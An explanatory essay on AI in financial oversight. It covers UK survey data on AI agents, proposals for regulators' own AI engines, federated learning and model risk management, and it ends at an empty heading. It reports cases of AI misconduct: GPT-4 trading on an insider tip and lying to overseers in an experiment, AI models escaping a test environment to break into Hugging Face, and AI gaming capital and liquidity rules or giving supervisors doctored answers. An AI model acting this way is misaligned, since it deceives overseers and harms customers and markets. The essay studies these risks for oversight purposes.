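# Can regulators keep effective oversight of a financial system that depends on AI?

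## What financial oversight consists of, and how much of finance AI now runs

Financial oversight is the work that public bodies do to keep banks, insurers, investment firms and markets sound and honest. Most countries divide it among several bodies. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the central bank, the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers can meet their debts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and how traders behave. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, drafts the laws the others act under. An authority is any public body with power over the financial system. A supervisor is an authority, or its staff, that monitors individual firms and enforces rules on them.

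Financial firms now use artificial intelligence for part of their work, and authorities have started to use it to supervise them. The question is whether authorities can still understand, control and answer for what happens once some of that AI does work that can't be stopped without serious harm. The answer depends a good deal on what oversight involves day to day and on how much work has been handed to AI so far.

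### What authorities do

Much of financial oversight consists of writing rules and checking that firms follow them. The best-known rules set a minimum for capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. If a bank makes £100 of loans with £92 from depositors and £8 from shareholders, it can lose £8 on those loans before depositors' money is at risk. Firms regularly report their loans, losses and cash to supervisors, who check the reports for signs of trouble. Supervisors also visit firms, interview staff, go through files and question directors.

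Some large banks calculate their minimum capital with their own statistical models, called internal models, which they can use only with their supervisor's permission. So supervisors were judging whether to trust such models well before the current wave of AI.

In a stress test, an authority invents a severe recession, with house prices falling and unemployment rising, and banks estimate how much they would lose. A bank whose capital would fall too low may have to raise more, or pay less to its shareholders. Authorities can also fine firms that break the rules, restrict their business, ban their managers or withdraw their licences. In a crisis, the central bank can lend cash to a bank, taking its good assets as security. Without that cash, even a sound bank can fail if all its depositors want their money on the same day, because most of that money is tied up in long-term loans.

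Most of this is microprudential work, which concerns the soundness of single firms. Macroprudential work concerns the stability of the whole system, which can be at risk even when each firm looks sound. Suppose fifty funds hold the same bond and each has a rule to sell if the price drops by 5%. An inspector who looked at any one fund would probably call the rule sensible, but all fifty selling at once can turn a small fall into a crash.

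In Britain the macroprudential job belongs to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which reports on it twice a year. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the committee treated AI as a risk of this system-wide kind. It wrote that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. It also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, singly and in groups. (An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with limited human direction.)

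The Bank has also begun to test for such effects. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter that Parliament's Treasury Committee published in April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on "herding". Herding is the problem of the fifty funds, with AI agents in place of the selling rule. If the agents respond to similar signals, they may all sell at once without anyone having planned it.

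*The Mills Review* of AI in retail finance, written for the FCA, argues that as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, risks shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. If that's right, inspecting firms one by one will catch a smaller share of the important risks, however well supervisors do it.

### Effective oversight and essential systems

Oversight of a system is effective when someone understands what it does, someone can change or stop it, and a person or body answers for it. For example, if a bank uses an AI system to block card payments as suspected fraud, the bank, and if necessary the supervisor, should be able to find out why it blocks particular payments. The bank should be able to correct the system or switch it off, and the supervisor should be able to insist that it does. If the system locks thousands of customers out of their accounts, a named manager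 should have to answer for it.

One of these can easily exist without the others. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built an AI system or bought it. Being responsible for a system doesn't give anyone at the firm the knowledge to explain it, although the FCA also expects firms to show that they understand its autonomy, risks and controls. Similarly, a supervisor might understand a payment system thoroughly and have full legal power to halt it, but not dare to because shops and employers would be unable to pay anyone the next morning.

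In that last case the system is essential, meaning that its removal would interrupt a vital service because no ready substitute exists. A tool that summarises meetings isn't essential, since a bank can carry on without it. A fraud filter on card payments might be, depending on what else the bank has. The bank can switch the AI off if it keeps a second supplier, or an older filter that staff test every few months. The same software would be essential at a bank whose only backup was an older filter that it let lapse three years ago. A system can therefore become essential gradually, through decisions about staff and spare capacity that nobody thought of as decisions about AI.

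### Firms that rely on AI, and authorities that rely on AI

Arguments about AI in finance often conflate two kinds of dependence. Firms may come to rely on AI to lend, insure, trade and move money, and authorities may come to rely on it to supervise those firms. The technology supervisors use in their own work is called suptech. For example, the FCA is developing an AI agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026).

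Banks' use of AI should be distinguished from supervisors' use of it because the two fail differently. If a bank's AI goes wrong, an outside body is responsible for noticing. A failure of the supervisor's own AI may leave no trace, because a supervisor whose system misses a market manipulation sees nothing unusual. If the bank and the supervisor both use the same underlying model, a flaw in it could in principle cause an error at the bank and hide it from the supervisor.

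Many financial firms and regulators use the same AI supplier, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 63% of firms and 65% of regulators used internal workflows built on outside suppliers' foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was the most common supplier to both groups, with 76% of firms and 48% of regulators using its models. However, 24% of regulators used no foundation models, and 46% reported using no cloud infrastructure, which is computing that a supplier runs in its own data centres and rents out.

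So regulators and the firms they oversee share suppliers to a considerable extent. But these figures measure use, and an organisation can use AI without depending on it. If a regulator's staff use a chatbot to summarise documents, they can go back to reading the documents themselves, as long as there are still enough of them.

### The Bank of England and FCA survey of 2026

The best recent evidence from firms comes from Britain. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI since 2019, and they published the fourth round, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others submitted 196 responses. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of these covered the full questionnaire, including the detailed questions on AI agents.

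Of the 196 firms, 86% said they used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the size of the rise is uncertain. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed after 2024, and the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the survey was voluntary and open only during July. Firms with an AI programme have more reason to fill in a long optional form, so 86% is probably too high for the sector as a whole. Firms also reported their own AI use, and nobody seems to have checked their answers.

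The surveyed firms vary widely in how much AI they run. Almost half reported ten systems or fewer, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems in the survey, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that the top ten respondents held 62% of the "high-materiality" systems, which firms themselves rated as most important. In the figures that follow, a percentage of firms gives a small broker the same weight as a giant bank, while a percentage of systems mostly reflects what a few very large firms have chosen to do.

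Much of what the AI does is back-office work. Wraight puts the share of operations and IT at roughly 31% of all systems, up from about 22% two years earlier, and no other area passed 11%. Generative AI, which produces text or code, accounted for 56% of systems. Only around 7% of systems were rated high-materiality, down from 16% two years earlier.

The fall in share from 16% to 7% could be misleading, because Wraight reports that the absolute number of high-materiality systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled. Firms seem to have added some important systems and many more minor ones, though the change in respondents makes any exact growth rate a guess.

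### How much the agents may do

Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT gives a breakdown by how much autonomy the agents are allowed. A firm can appear in more than one row, and the last column converts the percentages into numbers of firms out of 105.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Roughly how many |
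|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The 2% figure has had most of the attention, but it represents only about two firms, and one more or one fewer would have made it 3% or 1%. It is safe to conclude that broad autonomy was rare among these respondents in the summer of 2026, but the sample is too small to support a much more precise claim. The 46% figure deserves more attention than it gets. Those firms already had agents that carried out some actions within rules people had set beforehand, and a reader who sees only the 2% could easily assume that the agents elsewhere just give advice.

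Firms were most reluctant to use agents where a mistake would directly move money or decide a customer's case. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms were more willing to use agents for automated customer communications, with 16% already doing so and 34% either doing so or planning to. The most common agents were for coding and office productivity.

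JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a Financial Times report of 13 November. The restriction applies to the decision about what to buy or sell. Trading firms have for decades let conventional algorithms send orders without a person approving each one.

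Figures from Hong Kong also give some reason for caution about the word "agent". The securities regulator there surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026, and HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% had adopted agentic AI and a further 25% were running pilots. The Hong Kong and British surveys probably defined "agent" or deployment differently, since large international groups in Hong Kong are unlikely to be so far behind a British sample that includes many smaller firms. If so, the British figure of 80% depends partly on a generous definition.

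The evidence suggests that AI is widespread in British finance, but that AI acting on its own in essential functions is still rare. The survey can't show exactly how rare, because firms rated how important each system was to them, and even a very important system can have a substitute.

### Bought-in systems and the suppliers behind them

The survey's figures on suppliers come closer to the question of substitutes. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to firms, their share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

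Firms understand the AI systems they buy much less well than those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. A contract can set out who pays when a system fails, but it is a poor guide to why the system failed or whether it is about to. Firms appear to know this, as 54% said that applying their usual model checks to vendors' models was a governance difficulty, and 34% cited limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

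Firms' controls were also stronger before launch than after it. Of the full-survey respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage, or periodic reviews of their systems. Checks after launch seem to matter most for products that a supplier can update at any time.

Relatively few companies supply the technology behind these many products. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The top three providers of model APIs, which let a firm's software send requests to a supplier's AI model, accounted for 54% of the relationships in that category. These are counts of relationships, so they don't show how much work runs through each one. The Cambridge report found similar concentration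 worldwide, with the top three cloud providers serving more than 80% of the industry. The Treasury has designated four cloud suppliers as critical third parties, which authorities may oversee directly because their failure could disrupt many financial firms. Among firms, 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

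An exit plan sets out how a firm would leave a supplier, either by moving to another or by doing the work itself. Many firms described their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but according to Lewis Silkin only a minority had tested their exit plans. Until a firm tests its plan, neither it nor its supervisor knows whether the supplier has a ready substitute, which is half of the definition of an essential system.

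An AI system can become essential without being autonomous. A tool that only drafts recommendations would count as decision support on the survey's scale, but it becomes essential once a bank has let go of the people who could do the work without it.

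## The view that supervisors will lose control unless they run AI of their own

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, a researcher at the Bank of Canada, expect banks to let AI become essential whatever their managers now say about keeping it in check. In several papers and articles from 2025 the two economists argue that authorities will lose control of such a system unless they run capable AI themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, a paper they revised in July 2025, write that authorities are already losing an "arms race" with the private sector. (The views are their own, not the Bank of Canada's.)

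### How firms get ahead

The argument starts from competition. A bank that uses AI to manage its cash, price loans and trade may earn more than a rival that doesn't, so the rival has to follow or lose customers. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, therefore doesn't find promises such as "We will always have a human in the loop" credible so long as AI saves firms a lot of money. Staff also come to trust a system that handles simple tasks well, and they give it harder ones until it has a job it can't do. Supervisors feel much less pressure to adopt AI. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a firm that shuns AI earns lower profits and pays its managers less, while a supervisor that shuns it faces no comparable penalty.

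Firms can also afford to spend more on AI than their supervisors can. Danielsson and Uthemann, in *Taking advantage of AI*, cite JPMorgan's report that it spends over $1 billion a year on AI. Data and AI specialists at US banks earned a median of $901,000 in 2022, about as much as the best-paid central bank governors, according to Bloomberg figures in VoxEU's *How financial authorities can take advantage artificial intelligence*. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann put the cost of a good private AI system at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. They doubt that most authorities could find the money or the people to match it.

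A bank can set its AI to look for the cheapest way to satisfy the rules. Rules for single firms make a good target because they are written down and change slowly. The leverage ratio, for instance, compares a bank's capital with the total size of its exposures. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) suggest in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that AI could find derivatives contracts that amount to the same borrowing but count differently under the ratio. Danielsson calls gaming the rules within the law "adversarial compliance". Supervisors still rely largely on PDF reports, database extracts, inspections and conversations, and the bank's own systems produce the reports.

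Bankers and their lawyers have always looked for gaps in the rules. The new claim is that AI will let them find gaps faster than regulators can close them. Software might compare thousands of ways to structure a trade in an afternoon, while changing an international capital rule usually takes years. That seems plausible, but the leverage example is hypothetical, and the people drafting a rule could also use AI to find its gaps. Supervisors can often respond without a new rule, by telling a bank whose activities concern them to hold more capital, but they have to notice the problem first.

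### The supervisor, the bank and the AI

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more about the work. A homeowner can't watch a builder lay every brick, so she holds back the last payment until she knows the roof keeps out the rain. A bank supervisor is in a similar position. It wants the bank to be safe, while the bank's managers want profits and bonuses and know far more about the bank's risks. Fines, bans and the recovery of past bonuses bring the managers' interests closer to the public's.

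Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI adds a second stage to supervision. The supervisor has to control the bank, which in turn has to control its AI. The usual penalties work only at the first stage, because the threat of prison or a lost bonus doesn't deter software.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, who put GPT-4, a model from 2023, in charge of simulated share trading. The researchers told it that insider trading was unacceptable, then gave it an illegal tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. One experiment on an old model can't show how often a modern system would do this inside a bank with proper controls. In his slides, Danielsson adds a more recent case from outside finance. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company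 that hosts AI models. He takes this as an example of a narrow objective causing unintended harm.

In the Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that the liquidity coverage ratio may protect banks less once AI runs their treasuries, the departments that make sure banks always have enough cash. The ratio is an international rule that requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals they would face in 30 days of stress. It includes assumptions about how quickly customers would withdraw each kind of deposit.

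Suppose the rule requires banks to hold liquid assets equal to 5% of a certain class of household deposits, the share expected to leave. A bank with £10 billion of these deposits must hold £500 million. The bank tells its AI to satisfy the rule as cheaply as possible. The system finds that deposits from customers who arrive through price-comparison apps count towards the 5% class and cost little to attract, so it fills the bank with them. These customers are also the fastest to leave. In a scare, customers withdraw a fifth of the deposits in a week, and the bank needs £2 billion but has only £500 million in liquid assets. The bank complied with the ratio until the scare, and nobody there decided to take on deposits that were likely to leave quickly.

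The supervisor could still fine the bank, and a large enough fine would give managers a reason to test their systems or use simpler ones. The law already influences how firms use machinery by penalising the people who buy and operate it. Penalties therefore still work, but only to the extent that the bank can control its AI. That control may be weak when the AI comes from a supplier, because firms understand bought-in systems much less well than their own. The Systemic Risk Centre article adds that after a failure it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, an executive, the supplier or the model's developers were responsible.

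It isn't clear how many treasuries work like the one in the example. Danielsson's 2026 slides describe the treasury as already one of the largest users of AI in banks. That seems inconsistent with the 2026 British survey, in which operations and IT had by far the most AI systems. But the survey counted systems, so one treasury system that moves billions of pounds would barely affect the results.

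### What authorities would build

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to put AI engines inside the departments that supervise firms and watch over financial stability, instead of leaving AI to IT or innovation units. Staff could use an engine to try out a draft rule or to compare possible responses to a crisis. The proposals also include automatic central bank lending and the recruitment of AI specialists. (In 2023 the pair had suggested VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* column's six questions for deciding which regulatory tasks suit AI at all.)

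Each way of getting an AI engine has a drawback. A commercial model from a foreign supplier is probably the most capable, but confidential data about banks could leak through it. An open model on the authority's own computers is safer but probably weaker. The two economists lean towards a domestic company that sets up and runs an engine under the authority's control. Many countries have no company that makes a leading model, so the domestic company might have to run an open model from abroad. The exception among authorities, according to Danielsson, is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model.

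The engine would connect directly to banks' AI systems through an API, like those firms already use to send requests to their suppliers' models. An authority's AI could query a bank's AI to find out whether it would approve a loan application with certain features, or what it would recommend if the bank suddenly lost a source of funding. The bank wouldn't have to hand over its data or show how its model works.

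Such links would be most useful for questions about the whole system. Suppose an authority asks ten banks what they would sell if government bonds fell by 5% in a day, and the answers add up to £20 billion. The authority uses its AI to estimate that these sales would push the price down by another 3%, so it asks all ten banks again, this time about a fall of 8%. If the total barely changes, the market would probably settle. If it jumps to £60 billion, the authority has found a spiral of sales and falling prices that it could not have seen from any single bank's answer. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario of 2024 did something similar more slowly, and let participating firms adjust their strategies as conditions changed.

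Danielsson and Uthemann consider the links technically simple. They expect more trouble from law, data access and national sovereignty, and they stress that authorities would need the links in place before a crisis. They suggest, among other options, a link that activates only in an emergency.

### One round of federated learning

An engine also needs data. The law often stops authorities from sending theirs abroad, and sometimes they won't share it with another department in the same building. Danielsson and Uthemann propose federated learning as a way around this. Each authority would train a copy of a shared model on its own computers and pass on only the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that determine its output.

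In a hypothetical example, authorities in Britain, Canada and Sweden want a model that detects money laundering. A coordinator sends all three the same starting model. To keep the arithmetic short, the example follows only one weight, which starts at 0.40 and sets how strongly the model counts a payment to a newly opened account as a sign of laundering.

Each authority trains its copy on its own payment records and sends back the new value:

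| Authority | Records used | Weight after local training |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Canada | 300,000 | 0.50 |
| Sweden | 200,000 | 0.30 |

The coordinator then averages the three authorities' values for the weight, in proportion to the number of records each holds. Britain has half of the million records, Canada 30% and Sweden 20%, so the new weight is (0.5 × 0.60) + (0.3 × 0.50) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.51. The coordinator does the same for every other weight, and a real model may have millions or billions of them, then sends the result back for another round. After enough rounds, the three authorities have a model that reflects all their records, although no record has left its country. The British data has the most influence on the model, so it may not suit Sweden.

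### Whether the money matters

The evidence for the spending gap mostly covers private spending. The Systemic Risk Centre article gives a price for a private engine but no figure for what any authority spends on AI. JPMorgan's billion dollars presumably also pays for customer service and programming tools that have little to do with capital or liquidity rules. A fairer comparison would set what a bank spends on AI for its treasury and regulatory reports against what the supervisor spends on checking them. Banks probably spend more on that measure too, if only because they pay higher salaries, but these numbers don't show how much more.

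An authority also doesn't have to build a frontier model to use one. Danielsson and Uthemann conceded in their March 2024 VoxEU column that the cost problem is easy to overstate, because suppliers have already paid for the most expensive part of the training and authorities can adapt the finished models at a manageable cost. Danielsson now says open models are only months behind the best commercial ones. Most of the regulators in Cambridge's survey were already using outside suppliers' models.

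He replied in 2026 that an authority that buys the same models as the banks has the same blind spots. Supervisors are supposed to notice dangers that no single firm can see, but if they use the banks' own model, they may take everyone's agreement as evidence that all is well.

This argument is better than the one about money and partly undercuts it. If shared blind spots are the main danger, an authority that spent heavily on the best commercial model could end up worse off than one with a slightly weaker model of a different kind. Danielsson doubts that open models would help much, since their developers train them on much the same data. Authorities could test for shared blind spots by giving models from several suppliers the records of banks that later failed, with the names removed, and counting how often the models miss the same warning signs. Authorities also have confidential data on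 all of a bank's rivals, which no bank can buy.

Even with better models, supervisors would have a control problem of their own. Penalties wouldn't deter an authority's AI either, and an outside company may well have set it up. Danielsson and Uthemann also believe that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and each one differs from the last. They accept that an authority's AI would share this weakness but still expect it to be of considerable benefit. Their case for it is therefore stronger for routine supervision than for the crises that worry them most.

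### Whether a bank's AI would answer honestly

A bank could train its AI to give the authority reassuring answers. Volkswagen did something like this with diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A bank might also produce such a system without meaning to cheat, if its staff keep the authority's past questions and adjust the AI until its answers cause no trouble. The AI would then get better at answering those questions without necessarily becoming safer.

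Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to try. They also foresee the opposite distortion, in which a bank's AI predicts a disaster unless the authority steps in with public money. To counter both, they suggest asking several banks the same question and comparing the answers, and asking it in many forms so that a bank can't prepare for all of them.

Asking a bank's AI system varied questions should expose crude attempts to doctor its answers. Comparing answers across banks works less well when the banks use the same supplier or all want to be rescued, because their answers will then agree whether or not they are accurate. Checking the answers against what each bank's system later did on ordinary days would help, as would treating a doctored answer like any other false report to a supervisor, for which managers can be punished. Neither measure shows how the system would behave in a crisis unlike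 anything in its data.

The links would also create a security risk. Danielsson's December 2025 slides list "model extraction" among the attacks that have no comprehensive defence. An attacker who can query a model enough times can use the answers to build a rough copy. Anyone who broke into the authority's end of the links could use this method to learn how every large bank would react to a shock, and then trade ahead of them. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a piece for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) recommends system-wide exercises with AI in the scenarios. These exercises could collect some of the same information a few times a year without a permanent connection.

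### Whether shared weights keep secrets

Danielsson and Uthemann's strongest claim for federated learning, and their least secure, is that there is "practically no way" to work back from the network's weights to individual data points. They give two reasons in their Systemic Risk Centre article: training combines results from many countries, and the network has far more weights than it needs to fit its data.

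Weights can reveal more than this. Someone who has the starting model and the weights that one authority sent back can test invented records until some produce the same change in the weights. Researchers have recovered recognisable images and pieces of text in roughly this way. The method works best when a model has trained briefly on a few records, and gets much harder with large datasets and long training. A more modest attack tries only to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, which could be damaging enough if the record concerns an investigation. Having more weights than the task needs doesn't reliably protect the records, because a network can also use the extra weights to memorise individual records.

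Secure aggregation and differential privacy can help protect the data used to train a shared model. In secure aggregation, each pair of authorities agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its result and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel out in the total, so the coordinator gets the right average without seeing anyone's contribution. With only three members, though, any two could pool their figures and subtract them from the total to work out the third's. Differential privacy limits how far any one record can change the model's weights and then adds random noise, which puts a mathematical bound on what anyone can learn about that record. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially about rare patterns such as money laundering. Hiding a whole bank takes much more noise than hiding one payment, which is a problem for a financial stability model in a country with only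 five large banks.

The two economists could fairly reply that without this approach authorities would often share nothing, and that central banks bound by secrecy laws are safer partners than strangers on the internet. They also note that federated learning has already proved useful against fraud and money laundering. Their policy brief of May 2025 makes the more careful claim that shared weights are likely to be much less sensitive than the data itself. That is probably right if the authorities train on large sets of records and use the defences. Even so, an authority would be unwise to tell its lawyers that it had shared nothing confidential.

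Other economists share much of the diagnosis but would start with different policies. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* also warns about uniform models, speed and the difficulty of monitoring AI, and proposes combining competition and consumer protection policies with changes to prudential regulation and supervision. Competition policy might reduce the number of banks that depend on the same model, while an authority's own AI could at best help it notice that dependence.

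## The view that existing rules and firms' own accountability are enough

Many regulators see less need for new regulation. Britain's FCA holds that its existing rules apply to AI because a firm must treat its customers properly and control its risks whatever tools it uses. This approach is known as technology-neutral regulation. The FCA proposed no new rules when it published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

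### The case for rules that ignore the technology

A lender in Britain breaks the law if it charges customers of one ethnic group more than other customers with the same income and credit record, whether an underwriter, a spreadsheet or a neural network set the price. A special rule for AI would add little, and it might encourage the lender to go back to the spreadsheet and discriminate that way.

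The FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and largely leaves them to decide how. The National Law Review article describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints, then tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms assumed that their AI's output was clear without testing it on different groups of customers. The FCA could criticise them without a rule about language models.

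Supporters of this view also argue that a firm is better placed than a regulator to find the cheapest safeguard that works, because it chose the AI system, profits from it and can test it every day. If the firm has to pay for the harm the system causes, it has a reason to look for that safeguard.

Detailed AI rules would also be hard to write and age quickly. A rule for "AI agents" has to define them, and the gap between the British and Hong Kong surveys suggests that firms don't agree on what counts as one. A definition precise enough to enforce could be out of date before the rule took effect.

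Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, was not persuaded by this view. In its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, it asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The committee also wanted stress tests designed for AI. The Bank of England replied that it was already running simulations. The FCA's October examples partly provide the guidance the MPs wanted, but the FCA also says that no single approach fits every firm, so managers still have to judge how much testing is enough.

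A larger gap is that technology-neutral rules bind only regulated firms, while many people now take their financial questions to general-purpose chatbots. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on advice from these chatbots. The FCA has called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers, which would warn customers that nobody will compensate them but wouldn't give them anyone to hold responsible.

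The FCA itself seems to accept that AI agents raise questions its rules don't yet settle. It plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for "agentic finance", covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, and who is accountable for what the agents do. For instance, if a customer's AI agent accepts a loan from a lender's AI agent, someone has to decide whether the customer agreed to it.

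### How a manager comes to answer for an AI system

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers, because important decisions had passed through committees and no one person was clearly responsible for them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

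The bank TSB provides an example from before the current wave of AI. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't get at their money. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. The PRA didn't need to show that he had written bad code or known that the system would fail.

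The same reasoning could apply to a bank that buys an AI system and relies on the vendor's assurances about it, as most firms in the 2026 British survey did for the most important systems they bought. But the PRA took five years to reach its decision on Abarca, and a bank might replace its AI several times in that period.

The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where needed. Its October examples suggest that the threat of a penalty hasn't been enough for everyone. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems that emerged. The FCA doesn't seem to have said how many firms did this.

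### One lending system from approval to retirement

Managers need a routine for checking whether a system is fit to use. Banks already have one for statistical models, called model risk management, which covers how a firm tests, approves, monitors and retires its models. Under the PRA's principles, which took effect in 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models, a senior manager should take overall responsibility for the routine. American bank regulators jointly set out their own principles in April in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The example of an imaginary British bank that follows much the same steps shows how they fit together.

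The bank wants an AI system to decide applications for personal loans of up to £15,000. Staff write down what the system is for and how much depends on it. It will decide about £400 million of lending a year, so the bank rates it as highly material and checks it more thoroughly. The bank also adds the system to the inventory of all its models and records who is responsible for it.

The developers train the system on loans from 2016 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022 and 2023. Other experts in the bank then look for faults, a process American regulators call "effective challenge". The regulators want these experts to be independent enough to be objective and to have enough standing to get things changed. On the test loans, the system predicts that 3.0% of the borrowers it approves will default, and 3.2% do. If the bank's old scorecard, a simple points system, had been used to approve the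 same number of people, 3.9% would have defaulted. The challengers accept the new system for personal loans only, and they agree that the bank will investigate if the default rate rises above 4%.

A year after launch, a sales manager wants to use the system for loans to small shops. It has never processed a shop's accounts, so the bank has to test it again for that use. Then unemployment rises, and defaults on personal loans reach 4.6%. The bank tightens every approval by a fixed margin while the developers retrain the system on newer loans. Two years later, retraining no longer helps, and the bank retires the system. Staff cut off its access to customer data but archive its records so the bank can still answer a customer who complains about an old refusal.

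This routine can stop a bad system before launch. In one case from the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a large international bank built a machine learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently beat the older model. The training data also turned out to be unlike the data the model would meet in use. The bank postponed the project and kept the older model. (The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It picked the case to illustrate good practice, so it says little about how often banks do this.)

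The routine works less well when a system changes faster than its results come in. A personal loan can take a year or more to go bad. If the bank updates its model every month, it may have made a dozen updates before it learns how well the first version selected borrowers. The FSB recommends closer monitoring of models that update themselves, but this doesn't shorten the wait for loan results. A supplier may also change the model behind its product without adequate notice, so that the bank is no longer using the system it approved.

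### What the American guidance leaves out

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the American text, which replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The text still covers other kinds of AI and traditional statistical models.

The imaginary lending system would therefore fall within the guidance if it used conventional machine learning to estimate the chance of default. If the bank had a large language model read each application and decide, the guidance wouldn't cover it, although the customer, the loan and the possible loss would be the same. Treating the two systems differently is close to the opposite of technology-neutral regulation, but the agencies add that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools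 outside the guidance.

The exclusion of generative AI matters less in practice than it might seem, because the guidance isn't enforceable for any kind of model. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. The main effect of the exclusion is that the guidance gives banks and their examiners no agreed account of what good control of generative AI looks like. This gap is largest for banks with over $30 billion in assets, because the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to them.

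The agencies don't present the exclusion as final. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, so for now American banks have less official guidance on AI lending than before.

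American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The growth rate is less striking than it looks, because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022 and there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021. The gaps in insurance could even help deter failures, since a bank that can't pass on the cost of a failure has more reason to prevent it.

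### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

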